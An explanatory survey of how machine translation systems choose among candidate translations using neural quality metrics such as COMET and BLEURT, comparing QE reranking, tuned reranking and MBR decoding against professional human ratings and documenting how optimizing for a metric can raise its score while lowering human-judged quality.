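# Reranking machine translations with neural quality metrics, and how the metrics get overfitted

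## How is the quality of a translation measured?

Machine translation systems can produce many translations of the same sentence. Reranking means generating a set of them, called the candidate pool, and keeping the one that scores highest on a measure of quality. Early work mostly used simple formulas as the measure. Around 2021 researchers began to use neural metrics instead, which are trained models that predict how people would rate a translation. The best known is COMET, which the translation company Unbabel released in 2020.

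Choosing translations by a metric more or less automatically raises their score on that metric, but it doesn't necessarily make them better. Researchers call it metric overfitting when the score improves more than human-judged quality does. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compared several ways of choosing translations. In one test, an English–Russian system produced 200 candidates for each sentence, and COMET-QE, a close relative of COMET, was used to pick one. The average COMET score rose from 0.536 to 0.621. But professional translators, rating the output from 1 to 5, gave the picked translations an average of 3.25, compared with 3.62 for the system's default output.

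Both numbers need some unpacking, starting with the human one.

### Human ratings

The simplest way to get a rating is direct assessment, in which a rater reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly event where research teams run their systems on a shared test set, made this its official method in 2017. It is quick, and raters need no special training. Direct assessments are still the most abundant data for training neural metrics, according to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

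A single score from an untrained rater is an unreliable guide, though. At WMT 2020, researchers and translators rated the translations out of English, while crowd workers rated those into English by comparing them with a reference, a human translation of the same source. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators rate the best systems' output again. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of nine, but the professionals ranked it second, behind another human translation. Most automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the original WMT ratings did. So when a metric disagrees with human raters, that is weak evidence against the metric if the raters were crowd workers, and much stronger evidence if they were professionals, as they were in the English–Russian test.

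The professionals worked with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that came out of two EU research projects. MQM raters mark up to five errors in each segment (a sentence or short passage) rather than giving an overall score. They label each error with a category, such as accuracy or terminology, and a severity. Freitag and colleagues then compute the score by counting 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a segment too garbled for individual errors to be identified. A translation with one major and two minor errors gets 7. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it kept the ranking of systems stable while still distinguishing between them.

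These are penalty points, so 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible score. Other papers reverse the scale, so an MQM score can't be interpreted without knowing which direction is better. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) subtract the penalty from 100, with weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors and an adjustment for sentence length. A flawless translation gets 100, and there is no minimum score. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* also puts good translations near 100. For English–Russian, the human reference got 99.30, the system's ordinary output 79.78 and the reranked output 76.25, so a second set of professional raters confirmed the drop in quality. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), another early study of choosing translations by neural metric, uses the Google weights, so lower MQM scores are better in its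 results.

MQM is also expensive. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it can cost up to ten times as much per segment as direct assessment. The annotation teams are small. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) lists 11 professional translators for the two language pairs that Google covered at WMT 2022, and four for the one that Unbabel covered. Scores also vary between teams. When Kocmi and colleagues hired experienced MQM annotators to redo part of a 2023 evaluation, the new team marked 0.53 errors per segment, compared with the original team's 3.37. The two teams still agreed on which system was better in about 95% of system pairs. Comparisons of MQM scores within one study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons across studies.

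The same paper proposes error span annotation (ESA) as a compromise. The rater marks each error as minor or major, without a category, and then gives a score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. Bilingual speakers and translators using ESA agreed with the original MQM ranking on about 95% of pairs, as did the second MQM team. WMT has since adopted ESA and used it for 14 of 16 language pairs in 2025. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) adapts it to rating several translations of one source on the same screen, with scores in steps of 5% and a description for each band. For example, a translation at 85% or above needs little or no proofreading, and one between 25% and 40% needs a major rewrite.

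### Lexical metrics

Developers can't hire translators to judge every experiment, so they routinely rely on automatic metrics. The older ones are lexical. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with the reference and penalises translations that are too short. chrF counts shared character sequences instead. Neither metric needs training or uses the source text. If the reference reads "the talks collapsed" and the translation reads "negotiations broke down", BLEU counts no matches, even though the meaning is the same. Translations have also improved so much that good ones often differ from the reference in wording but not in meaning, which Rei and colleagues gave as a reason for building a different kind of metric.

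### How COMET computes a score

COMET replaces the counting with a learned prediction. It takes the source, the translation and the reference as input. A language model pretrained on many languages (XLM-RoBERTa in the original version) encodes each text separately. At each layer, it turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A pooling step then takes a weighted mix of the layers for each token, with weights learned in training, and averages over all the tokens. This gives one vector per text: *s* for the source, *h* for the translation (the "hypothesis") and *r* for the reference.

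The next step sets the vectors against each other and joins the results into one long vector:

x = [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]

⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the bars give the absolute difference of each entry. When the translation closely resembles the reference, the entries of |h−r| are near zero. The source is used only in these comparisons. Rei and colleagues gained almost nothing by adding *s* itself, which is consistent with earlier findings that the vectors of different languages are not very well aligned.

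The long vector then goes into a small neural network, the regression layer, which outputs a single number. The developers train the model on translations that people have rated, adjusting its weights to minimise the mean squared error, the average of (predicted score − human score)². They first train the regression layer alone and then the encoder along with it. They trained COMET-22, the version that many later studies use, on direct assessments that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019, plus one further corpus.

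A COMET score is thus a prediction of a human rating, extrapolated from translations that people rated in the past. Zouhar and colleagues point out that those were usually valid machine translations, so the model has had few examples of stranger text to learn from. They also found that the score depends on the software version. The same English–Chinese translations scored 0.911 under an outdated version of the COMET package and 0.862 under the current one, a gap that could easily be mistaken for a real difference between two systems.

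No reference exists when a system translates new text, so a quality estimation (QE) metric is trained to score a translation using only the source and the translation itself. COMET-QE is a version of COMET trained this way. It can be used for reranking, but because the two metrics are closely related, a high COMET score provides little independent evidence that COMET-QE chose good translations.

Four other neural metrics come up often:

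- BLEURT encodes the translation together with the reference and makes no use of the source. Its developers trained it on direct assessments.
- CometKiwi is a QE metric from 2022. It encodes the translation together with the source, and its training data are the same as COMET-22's.
- XCOMET marks error spans in the manner of MQM as well as giving a score, and it works with or without a reference. Its two versions have 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters.
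- MetricX is Google's series. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) present the latest version covered here in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*. It starts from Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, and learns first from direct assessments and then from a mixture of direct assessments and MQM scores.

### Checking metrics against people

The evidence that these metrics can be trusted comes mainly from WMT. Each year the conference has human ratings of translations from many systems, metric developers score the same translations, and the organisers measure how well the two sets of scores agree. At system level, they average each system's scores over the test set and check whether the metric ranks the systems in the same order as the raters did. At segment level, they compare two translations of the same passage and check whether the metric scores the one that people rated higher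 above the other.

A metric can order systems well even if it is often wrong about single sentences, because many of its errors cancel out when scores are averaged. Reranking is entirely a segment-level task that uses the metric to choose one translation of one sentence, so there is no averaging to cancel out the errors.

Metrics have never agreed very closely with people on individual segments. Rei and colleagues tested COMET on pairs of translations from WMT 2019 whose direct assessment scores differed by more than 25 points, which meant that people had seen a clear difference. They measured agreement as τ = (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of pairs the metric orders as people did and D is the number it orders wrongly or scores as equal. For English to German, the COMET version trained on MQM scores reached 0.398 and BLEU reached 0.248. COMET therefore ordered about 70% of the pairs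 correctly and BLEU about 62%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This was a real advance, but COMET still got about 30% of these easier comparisons wrong.

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) describe an evaluation of more recent metrics in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. The figures below are averages over the 14 language pairs with references. The system-level figure measures how well a metric agrees with human ratings about which of two systems is better, taking into account the uncertainty in those ratings. The segment-level figure is the metric's accuracy in comparing pairs of translations of the same source, with an allowance for ties.

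| Metric | Type | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | general language model, prompted for a score | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | reasoning model (OpenAI o3) with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| chrF | lexical | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | lexical | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | neural | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | neural, with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | control: input is the translation alone | 0.572 | 0.494 |
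| CometKiwi | neural, QE | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Large language models did best at ordering systems, though GPT-4.1 did poorly on single segments. chrF beat COMET-22 and MetricX-25 at both the system and segment level, contrary to the results of recent years. The organisers could not fully explain this, but they had deliberately picked difficult source texts in longer, paragraph-like segments, which left fewer segments to score, and had added many new languages. One unusual year is not enough to justify a return to lexical metrics such as chrF. The results at the bottom of the table are harder to dismiss. CometKiwi, the kind of metric people use for reranking, scored slightly below Sentinel-cand at both levels, even though Sentinel-cand is a control that is given neither the source nor the reference and so cannot measure whether a translation is faithful.

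Validating a metric by its correlation with human ratings also assumes that the translations weren't selected for their high scores on that metric. Reranking violates this assumption by keeping the highest-scoring of 200 candidates. A candidate can score highest because it is a good translation or because the metric overestimates its quality. Even a higher correlation on ordinary output wouldn't show how often overestimation is the reason.

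This problem also affected the 2025 evaluation, because some competing teams had tuned their translation systems on automatic metrics. Lavie and colleagues therefore repeated the system-level analysis using only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's agreement with human raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756, while chrF's barely changed (0.789 to 0.786). They attributed this to tuning, which is probably largely right. But Sentinel-cand's agreement rose even more, by 0.112, and a team is unlikely to have tuned its translator on a metric that ignores the source. Perhaps tuning on COMET also raises scores from other metrics trained on the same kind of ratings. The smaller set of systems may also have been easier to rank.

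The translation competition's organisers warned that their preliminary 2025 ranking, which used automatic metrics, might favour systems that use reranking, and said that the official ranking would come from human evaluation (Kocmi et al., 2025).

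## How does a metric choose one translation out of many?

Quality-aware decoding methods use one or more metrics to choose a translation from a pool of candidates. Ordinary decoding uses no metric and searches for a translation with a high probability under the translation model.

That probability comes from the way a neural model builds a sentence, one token at a time. At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including a special token that ends the sentence. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole translation, which papers usually report as a logarithm:

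log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + …

Here x is the source and y the translation. Log-probabilities are negative, and a value closer to 0 means a more probable translation.

A sentence has far too many possible translations to compare them all, so most systems use beam search. It keeps a fixed number of partial translations, and at each step it extends each one with every possible next token and discards all but the most probable results. The number it keeps is the beam size. Greedy search is beam search with a beam size of 1.

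### Why not take the most probable translation?

A wider beam finds more probable translations, but in neural systems, widening it too far usually lowers translation quality. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) tested a range of beam sizes on eight language pairs. For almost every pair, quality fell beyond a certain size, which ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. Wider beams also return more copies of the source sentence. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found copies in 2.6% of English–French outputs at a beam size of 1 and 3.5% at 20. Earlier statistical systems, by contrast, benefited from beams of 100 to 500, according to *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018).

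*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used an exact search, which always finds the most probable translation. This is feasible because adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of 2,169 English–German test sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search with a beam size of 10 missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, which is partly why it got a BLEU score of 30.3, compared with 2.1 for exact search.

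Length accounts for much of this. Suppose a correct translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7. The product is about 0.0008, which is lower than the probability of an empty translation that the model rates at 0.001. The same bias can favor translations that leave out part of a sentence. In an example from the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a model scored a German sentence calling a man a former councillor higher than one that also mentioned his party. Many systems compensate by dividing the log-probability by the length. When Stahlberg and Byrne combined this with exact search on about half of their test set, the translations had roughly the right length, but the BLEU score was 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of plain beam search with a beam size of 10.

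Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the search for the most probable translation, known as maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, rather than the model. They sampled 1,000 translations of each test sentence according to the model's probabilities. Depending on the language pair, the empty translation appeared for between 2.8% and 33.3% of the sentences, and then only about once per 1,000 samples. For news in English and German, the 1,000 samples together covered only 7% to 9% of the total probability on average. An empty translation can therefore be the most probable single outcome and still be very improbable, because a huge number of other translations share the rest of the probability. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that a single output is a poor basis for judging a model, but it examines what causes bad outputs and whether probability-based search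 can still be useful.

Good translations can also be quite improbable according to the model. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* gives the example of a German sentence saying that an outbreak had come "mit Ansage", meaning that people could see it coming. Beam search translated this literally as "with announcement", while a human translator wrote "predictably". The model assigned the beam search translation a log-probability of −2.82 and the human translation −18.1.

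### Producing the candidates

The simplest way to get a pool is to take all the translations in the final beam instead of only the best one. They all have a high probability but are typically very similar, which leaves a metric little to choose from.

Sampling gives more variety. Plain sampling, also called ancestral sampling, draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. But there are so many improbable tokens that together they can have a substantial chance of being drawn. *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023) shows one step of an English–German translation where all but five of the 32,000 tokens had a probability below 2%, yet the probabilities of those improbable tokens added up to 21.4%. If every step of a 20-token sentence looked like that, fewer than 1% of samples would contain no improbable tokens.

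Other methods cut off the tail of the distribution before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, however certain the model is. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share p. That may be one or two tokens when the model is confident, but in another example from the same paper it took almost 400 tokens to reach 0.9. Epsilon sampling drops every token with a probability below a threshold ε, such as 0.02, which excludes the improbable tokens that nucleus sampling can keep when its set is large.

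Any of these methods can also use a temperature, τ. The system raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities and makes the samples more varied, while one below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Freitag and colleagues found that a low temperature was better for small pools and a higher one for large pools, as judged by BLEURT, the metric they also used to choose the translations.

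More diverse candidates can easily make the chosen translation worse. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, choosing among plain samples mostly gave lower scores than ordinary decoding. Candidates from beam search or from nucleus sampling with p = 0.6 gave much higher COMET scores. Label smoothing partly explains why plain samples did poorly. This common training technique moves some probability from the correct token to all the others, so unlikely tokens are sampled more often. Training a small model without it improved plain sampling a lot, though not enough to catch up.

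Epsilon sampling seems to be a good compromise for translation, and at a temperature of 1 it also did best with the professional raters in Freitag and colleagues' study. In one of the study's examples, the German source says that a security service is monitoring a curfew. MBR decoding, a selection rule described below, chose a nucleus sample in which a guard "keeps watch over the premises". Epsilon sampling could not have produced that translation because "premises" had a probability below 0.02.

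A typical sample is worse than the system's ordinary beam search output. *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2024) reports an average BLEURT score of 70.25 for single epsilon samples and 73.17 for beam search. But the best sample in a pool can be much better than the typical one. Eikema and Aziz used METEOR, a lexical metric, to pick the sample closest to the human reference. Five to ten plain samples were enough to beat beam search for low-resource languages, and 15 to 25 were enough for English–German news. By that measure at least, the pool often contains a better translation than beam search's, but a system translating new text has no reference to help pick it out.

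### Four selection rules

**QE reranking.** The simplest rule scores every candidate with one QE metric q and keeps the highest:

ŷ = argmax q(x, y)

"Argmax" means the candidate y in the pool for which the expression is largest. Choosing translations by this rule caused the drop in human ratings in the English–Russian test described earlier. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* calls it fixed reranking, to distinguish it from a version with adjustable weights.

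**Tuned reranking.** This version combines several QE metrics with the model's log-probability:

ŷ = argmax [w₁q₁(x, y) + … + w_K q_K(x, y) + w₀ log p(y | x)]

The same paper used four QE metrics, including COMET-QE, and fitted the weights by minimum error rate training (MERT). MERT adjusts one weight at a time. It reranks the candidates for a validation set, compares the chosen translations with human references using a metric such as COMET, and keeps the weight that gives the highest score. References are needed only for fitting. But if the fitting used COMET, COMET scores are no longer an independent measure of the result. A simpler way to combine metrics, with no weights to fit, is to average each candidate's rank across the metrics.

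**MBR decoding.** Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a reference-based metric and lets other candidates stand in for the missing reference. These stand-ins are called pseudo-references, and the metric that compares a candidate with them is the utility metric u. The rule keeps the candidate with the highest average score against M pseudo-references r₁ to r_M:

ŷ = argmax (1/M) [u(y, r₁) + … + u(y, r_M)]

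Ideally, the average would cover every translation a human might write, weighted by its probability. Nobody knows those probabilities, so MBR decoding uses the model's instead and estimates the average from a sample. "Risk" here means expected loss, and minimising it is the same as maximising expected utility. Usually the candidates and the pseudo-references are the same set of samples. Freitag and colleagues keep duplicate samples so that more probable translations count for more. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, remove duplicates and report that this made no difference to their results.

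Eikema and Aziz point out that choosing the most probable translation is a special case of MBR decoding, where the utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 for everything else. An empty translation can score highest under that utility, but it does badly under one that rewards partial similarity because it resembles almost nothing else in the pool.

**Reranking followed by MBR.** The last rule uses tuned reranking to select the M highest-scoring candidates, then applies MBR decoding to those. MBR decoding takes less computation on this smaller pool, which should also contain better pseudo-references.

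### A worked example

Suppose a system has produced three candidates, A, B and C. The numbers here are invented, and for simplicity the utility of A against B equals that of B against A.

| Candidate | Log-probability | QE score | Utility against the other two | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9 | 0.80 | 0.70 (B), 0.90 (C) | 0.80 |
| B | −12 | 0.84 | 0.70 (A), 0.68 (C) | 0.69 |
| C | −8 | 0.78 | 0.90 (A), 0.68 (B) | 0.79 |

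C is the most probable candidate, QE reranking chooses B, and MBR decoding chooses A. With tuned reranking, the choice depends on the weights. With a weight of 1 on the QE score and 0.01 on the log-probability, the totals are 0.71 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.70 for C, so B wins. If the log-probability weight is raised to 0.015, A wins, and at 0.03, C wins. MERT would choose whichever range of weights worked best on the validation set.

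We can't tell from the numbers which choice is right. B might be the only candidate that gets an idiom right, which would explain why it is improbable and unlike the others. Or it might be a fluent mistranslation whose error the QE metric doesn't detect. QE reranking chooses B in both cases because it uses only the metric's scores and ignores the model's probabilities and the similarity between candidates.

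Tuned reranking uses more information, but its sources aren't independent. Three of the four QE metrics in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* were trained to predict direct assessments, so they probably share some of their mistakes. The log-probability can lower the rank of a bizarre candidate that the metrics overrate, but it also counts against "predictably" in the outbreak example.

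MBR decoding chooses the candidate that agrees most with the rest of the pool. A wins because it is close to both of the others, especially C. This works well when the candidates contain different mistakes, since a mistake that appears in only one candidate makes that candidate less similar to the rest. But if most candidates mistranslate an ambiguous word in the same way, MBR decoding rejects the correct translation because it differs from the majority.

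The utility metric can also score translations wrongly. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* warns that metrics may be unreliable when the pseudo-reference is a poor translation or when the candidate is unlike anything they were designed to score. Amrhein and Sennrich are similarly concerned that samples contain errors that are rare in the beam search output on which neural metrics were trained, and that the metrics were not trained to compare one machine translation with another. The developers of one version of BLEURT added random sentence pairs to its training data to try to prepare it for very bad candidates. Averaging over many pseudo-references helps with errors that vary from one comparison to the next, but not when the metric consistently fails to detect a type of mistake.

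Reranking followed by MBR decoding has some of the problems of both methods. If the reranker discards the best candidate, MBR decoding can't choose it, and the remaining pseudo-references are the ones that the QE metrics scored highly. The reranker also has to keep enough candidates for MBR decoding to tell them apart. If only A and B remain in the example, each has an average utility of 0.70, so MBR decoding can't choose between them.

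A real metric might not produce a tie, because many metrics, including COMET, give a different score when the candidate and the reference swap places. In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) tested whether using both directions helps. Giving more weight to the reversed comparison generally lowered the results with BLEU, chrF and COMET, but improved them up to a point with BERTScore, a metric based on word vectors. They measured success with the same metric they used to choose the translations, so it's unclear whether people would have noticed any improvement.

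### What it costs

The rules differ greatly in how many scores they need. The table leaves out comparisons of a candidate with itself. The log-probability requires almost no extra computation, because the system computes it while generating the candidates.

| Rule | Scores needed | With N = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| QE reranking | N | 128 |
| Tuned reranking with K QE metrics | K × N | 512 with four metrics |
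| MBR decoding | N × (N − 1) | 16,256 |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR on the best M | K × N + M × (M − 1) | 752 with four metrics and M = 16 |

Doubling the number of candidates doubles the computation needed for reranking but roughly quadruples it for MBR decoding. That is why *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* reranked up to 200 candidates but used no more than 100 for MBR decoding.

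The 16,256 COMET scores take less computation than the number suggests, because COMET encodes each text separately. Amrhein and Sennrich run the large language model only once per sentence, or 129 times for 128 candidates and the source, and store the resulting vectors. Only the small regression layer has to run for every pair. BLEURT encodes texts jointly, so its encodings can't be reused this way.

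Vamvas and Sennrich go further and average the stored vectors of all the pseudo-references, so that each candidate needs only one comparison. With 1,024 candidates, standard MBR decoding with COMET-22 took 27.9 seconds per segment on their hardware, including 23.1 seconds for scoring. Averaging cut the scoring time to 1.1 seconds. The BLEURT score of the chosen translations fell slightly, from 74.93 to 74.67, but stayed well above the 73.17 of beam search. They recovered most of the loss by using the averaged vector only to narrow the pool to 20 candidates, then running standard MBR decoding on those. This took 6.3 seconds in total, mostly to generate the samples, compared with 0.2 for beam search.

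### From statistical to neural translation

Reranking and MBR decoding are both older than neural translation. Statistical systems could list their most probable translations, and in the early 2000s researchers began training rerankers to reorder these lists. Franz Josef Och published MERT in 2003. MBR decoding comes from statistical decision theory, and researchers applied it to parsing and speech recognition in the 1990s. Shankar Kumar and William Byrne applied it to machine translation in 2004, and several attempts to maximise BLEU followed.

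When neural systems became standard, most developers went back to searching for the most probable translation. A few studies around 2017 tried MBR decoding with candidates from beam search and reported that it needed very large beams. Eikema and Aziz revived the method in 2020 by using random samples instead. With 30 samples and METEOR as the utility metric, MBR decoding scored 34.9 on the English–Nepali test set, against 31.3 for beam search, but only 31.5 for English–German, where beam search scored 34.9. These are also METEOR scores, so any bias would favor MBR decoding.

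Neural metrics then replaced the lexical ones. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* was the first study to use them for MBR decoding, and the translations selected with them differed much more from beam search output than those selected with BLEU. Soon afterwards, *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* compared MBR decoding with reranking by QE metrics.

The basic method has changed little since then. Sakai and colleagues still draw 256 candidates by epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.02, and they also use these candidates as pseudo-references.

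## What did people think of the translations that the metrics chose?

Professional raters generally liked the translations that MBR decoding chose with BLEURT or COMET, and they liked those from tuned reranking at least as much. They disliked those that COMET-QE chose on its own. Most of the early evidence comes from two studies, one by researchers at Google and one by a group that included Unbabel.

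### MBR decoding with BLEURT

The Google study, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, tested English to German and German to English with translation models of 375 million parameters. For each sentence of the WMT 2021 news test set, the researchers drew 1,000 plain samples and let MBR decoding choose one, using five utility metrics in turn. Two were versions of BLEURT, and two were the lexical metrics BLEU and chrF. The fifth was YiSi, which compares word vectors and has no training on human ratings. Nine professional translators then marked errors with MQM, using Google's weights, so lower scores are better. These are the results for English to German:

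| Translation chosen by | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | Log-probability | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | −11.5 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | −11.2 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | −13.2 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | −11.4 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | −18.7 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | −24.4 | 1.661 |
| Human translator | 31.5 | 75.6 | −38.0 | 0.388 |

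Only the two BLEURT versions did significantly better than beam search. With v0.1, the improvement of 0.46 points equals one fewer major error in every eleven sentences. With v0.2, major errors from terms that didn't fit the context fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions fell from 18 to 7.

The BLEU score, meanwhile, dropped by 5.1 points with one version and 8.9 with the other, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would have concluded that the new method was much worse. BLEU dropped because the wording had changed. The researchers also used BLEU to measure how similar two sets of translations were. Beam search translations scored 77.0 against those from MBR decoding with BLEU, but only 39.8 against those from MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2. That is not far above the 31.4 between two human translators.

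The translations that people preferred also had low probabilities under the model. If the log-probabilities are natural logarithms, the v0.2 choices were typically about 400,000 times less probable than the beam search output, so a better search for probable translations wouldn't have found them. But less probable translations weren't always better, since the v0.2 choices were less probable than the v0.1 choices and had a slightly worse MQM score.

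Even these favorable results show signs of metric overfitting. BLEURT v0.2 scored its selections above the human translation, 79.0 to 75.6, although the raters gave those selections more than four times as many penalty points. Choosing by YiSi raised the YiSi score from 85.3 to 86.0, and choosing by chrF raised the chrF score from 62.5 to 64.1, but both produced worse MQM scores than beam search.

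For German to English, MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2 improved the MQM score from 0.345 with beam search to 0.272, but the difference was not significant. There was little to improve, since the beam search output had the equivalent of one minor error in every three sentences. That output also had a better score than the human translation, which got 0.447 and turned out to contain critical errors.

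### Where the Google study found a drop in quality

The researchers repeated the English–German test with a weaker model of 93 million parameters. This time three professionals rated each translation from 0 (worst) to 6 (best). MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2 had raised the larger model's rating from 4.47 to 4.67. It lowered the weaker model's rating from 4.31 to 3.55, even though that model's BLEURT score rose from 69.7 to 70.5.

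The researchers took candidates from one model and pseudo-references from the other to see whether the weaker model's samples did more harm as candidates or as pseudo-references. The BLEURT score was 76.2 with candidates from the larger model and pseudo-references from the weaker one, and 73.0 the other way round. Poor candidates seem to do more harm than poor pseudo-references, although no one rated the translations from these mixed setups.

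They also tried QE reranking on the larger model's samples, with two versions of COMET-QE:

| Translation chosen by | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | Human rating (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 4.67 |
| COMET-QE 2020 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 4.05 |
| COMET-QE 2021 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 3.44 |

Each version scored highest on its own scale, but the raters put both below beam search. Some of the chosen translations had serious errors or were unrelated to the source. MBR decoding tends to reject such outliers, and *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* calls this a "safety mechanism" that QE reranking lacks. This explanation is plausible, but MBR decoding also used a different metric, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

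### Five systems and four translation models

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* compared the rules more systematically. Its two large models, for English to German and English to Russian, came from a winning submission to WMT 2019. Their training data included more than 20 million translated sentence pairs and 100 million sentences with machine-made translations. The two small models, for English to German and English to French, were each trained on just over 200,000 sentence pairs from transcribed talks.

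The researchers first computed automatic scores for more than 150 combinations of candidates, metrics and rules per dataset. With the large models, the neural metrics often went up while BLEU and chrF went down. The researchers suspected that the rerankers might be exploiting flaws in the neural metrics, so they commissioned a human study of five systems:

- beam search with a beam size of 5
- fixed reranking with COMET-QE
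- tuned reranking, with weights fitted to maximise COMET
- MBR decoding with COMET
- tuned reranking followed by MBR decoding with COMET

The rerankers chose from 200 candidates while MBR decoding alone chose from 50, and the number of candidates has effects of its own. The large models generated candidates by nucleus sampling and the small ones by beam search.

The researchers hired professional translators and native speakers of the target language through a freelancing site. For each language pair, these raters scored translations of 300 sentences of up to 30 words on a 1-to-5 scale, seeing all the translations of a sentence side by side in random order. A 3 means the key information is right but details differ. A 4 means the meaning is essentially right but some expressions are unnatural, and a 5 requires natural wording as well.

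Fixed reranking with COMET-QE raised the COMET score for all four models and lowered the human rating for all four:

| Model | COMET, beam search | COMET, reranked | Rating, beam search | Rating, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large | 0.5795 | 0.6012 | 4.28 | 4.19 |
| English–Russian, large | 0.5361 | 0.6207 | 3.62 | 3.25 |
| English–German, small | 0.3028 | 0.4071 | 3.68 | 3.67 |
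| English–French, small | 0.4809 | 0.5553 | 3.92 | 3.63 |

For English–Russian, the reranker nearly doubled the gap in ratings between the machine translation and the human reference, which was rated 4.07. For English–French, the rating fell by 0.29 even though the candidates came from beam search, which rarely produces the bizarre, unrelated translations that turn up in plain samples. Such translations therefore can't fully explain COMET-QE's poor choices.

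The other three rules did much better. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over beam search.

| Model | Beam search | Tuned reranking | MBR | Tuned reranking, then MBR | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large | 4.28 | 4.33 | 4.27 | 4.30 | 4.51 |
| English–Russian, large | 3.62 | 3.65 | 3.66 | 3.72* | 4.07 |
| English–German, small | 3.68 | 3.90* | 3.79* | 3.83* | 4.38 |
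| English–French, small | 3.92 | 4.05* | 4.05* | 4.09* | 4.00 |

The small models benefited most. All six of their improvements were significant, compared with one of six for the large models, and for English–French all three rules' translations scored above the human reference. This seems to contradict the Google study, where MBR decoding made the weaker model's output worse. The candidate pools may explain the difference, since Google used plain samples and this study took the small models' candidates from beam search. But the utility metrics, languages and training data also differed.

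### The expert study

Unbabel's professional annotators also marked errors in the large models' output, because the raters' scores don't show what was wrong with a translation. Higher MQM scores are better here, unlike in Google's version, and a flawless translation gets 100. The annotators found no critical errors in German.

| System | German: major errors | German: MQM | Russian: major errors | Russian: critical errors | Russian: MQM |
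|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 139 | 95.66 | 239 | 49 | 79.78 |
| Fixed reranking | 204 | 93.47 | 254 | 80 | 76.25 |
| Tuned reranking | 109 | 96.20 | 141 | 45 | 85.97* |
| MBR | 161 | 94.38 | 182 | 40 | 83.65 |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 138 | 95.44 | 134 | 45 | 86.78* |
| Human reference | 67 | 97.04 | 11 | 0 | 99.30 |

Fixed reranking came last in both languages, and in Russian it increased critical errors from 49 to 80. Tuned reranking followed by MBR decoding had the best Russian score and 44% fewer major errors than beam search. Each of the two methods that used tuned reranking produced about half as many badly chosen words in Russian as beam search did. In German, both made far fewer mistakes in the level of formality but more in word choice.

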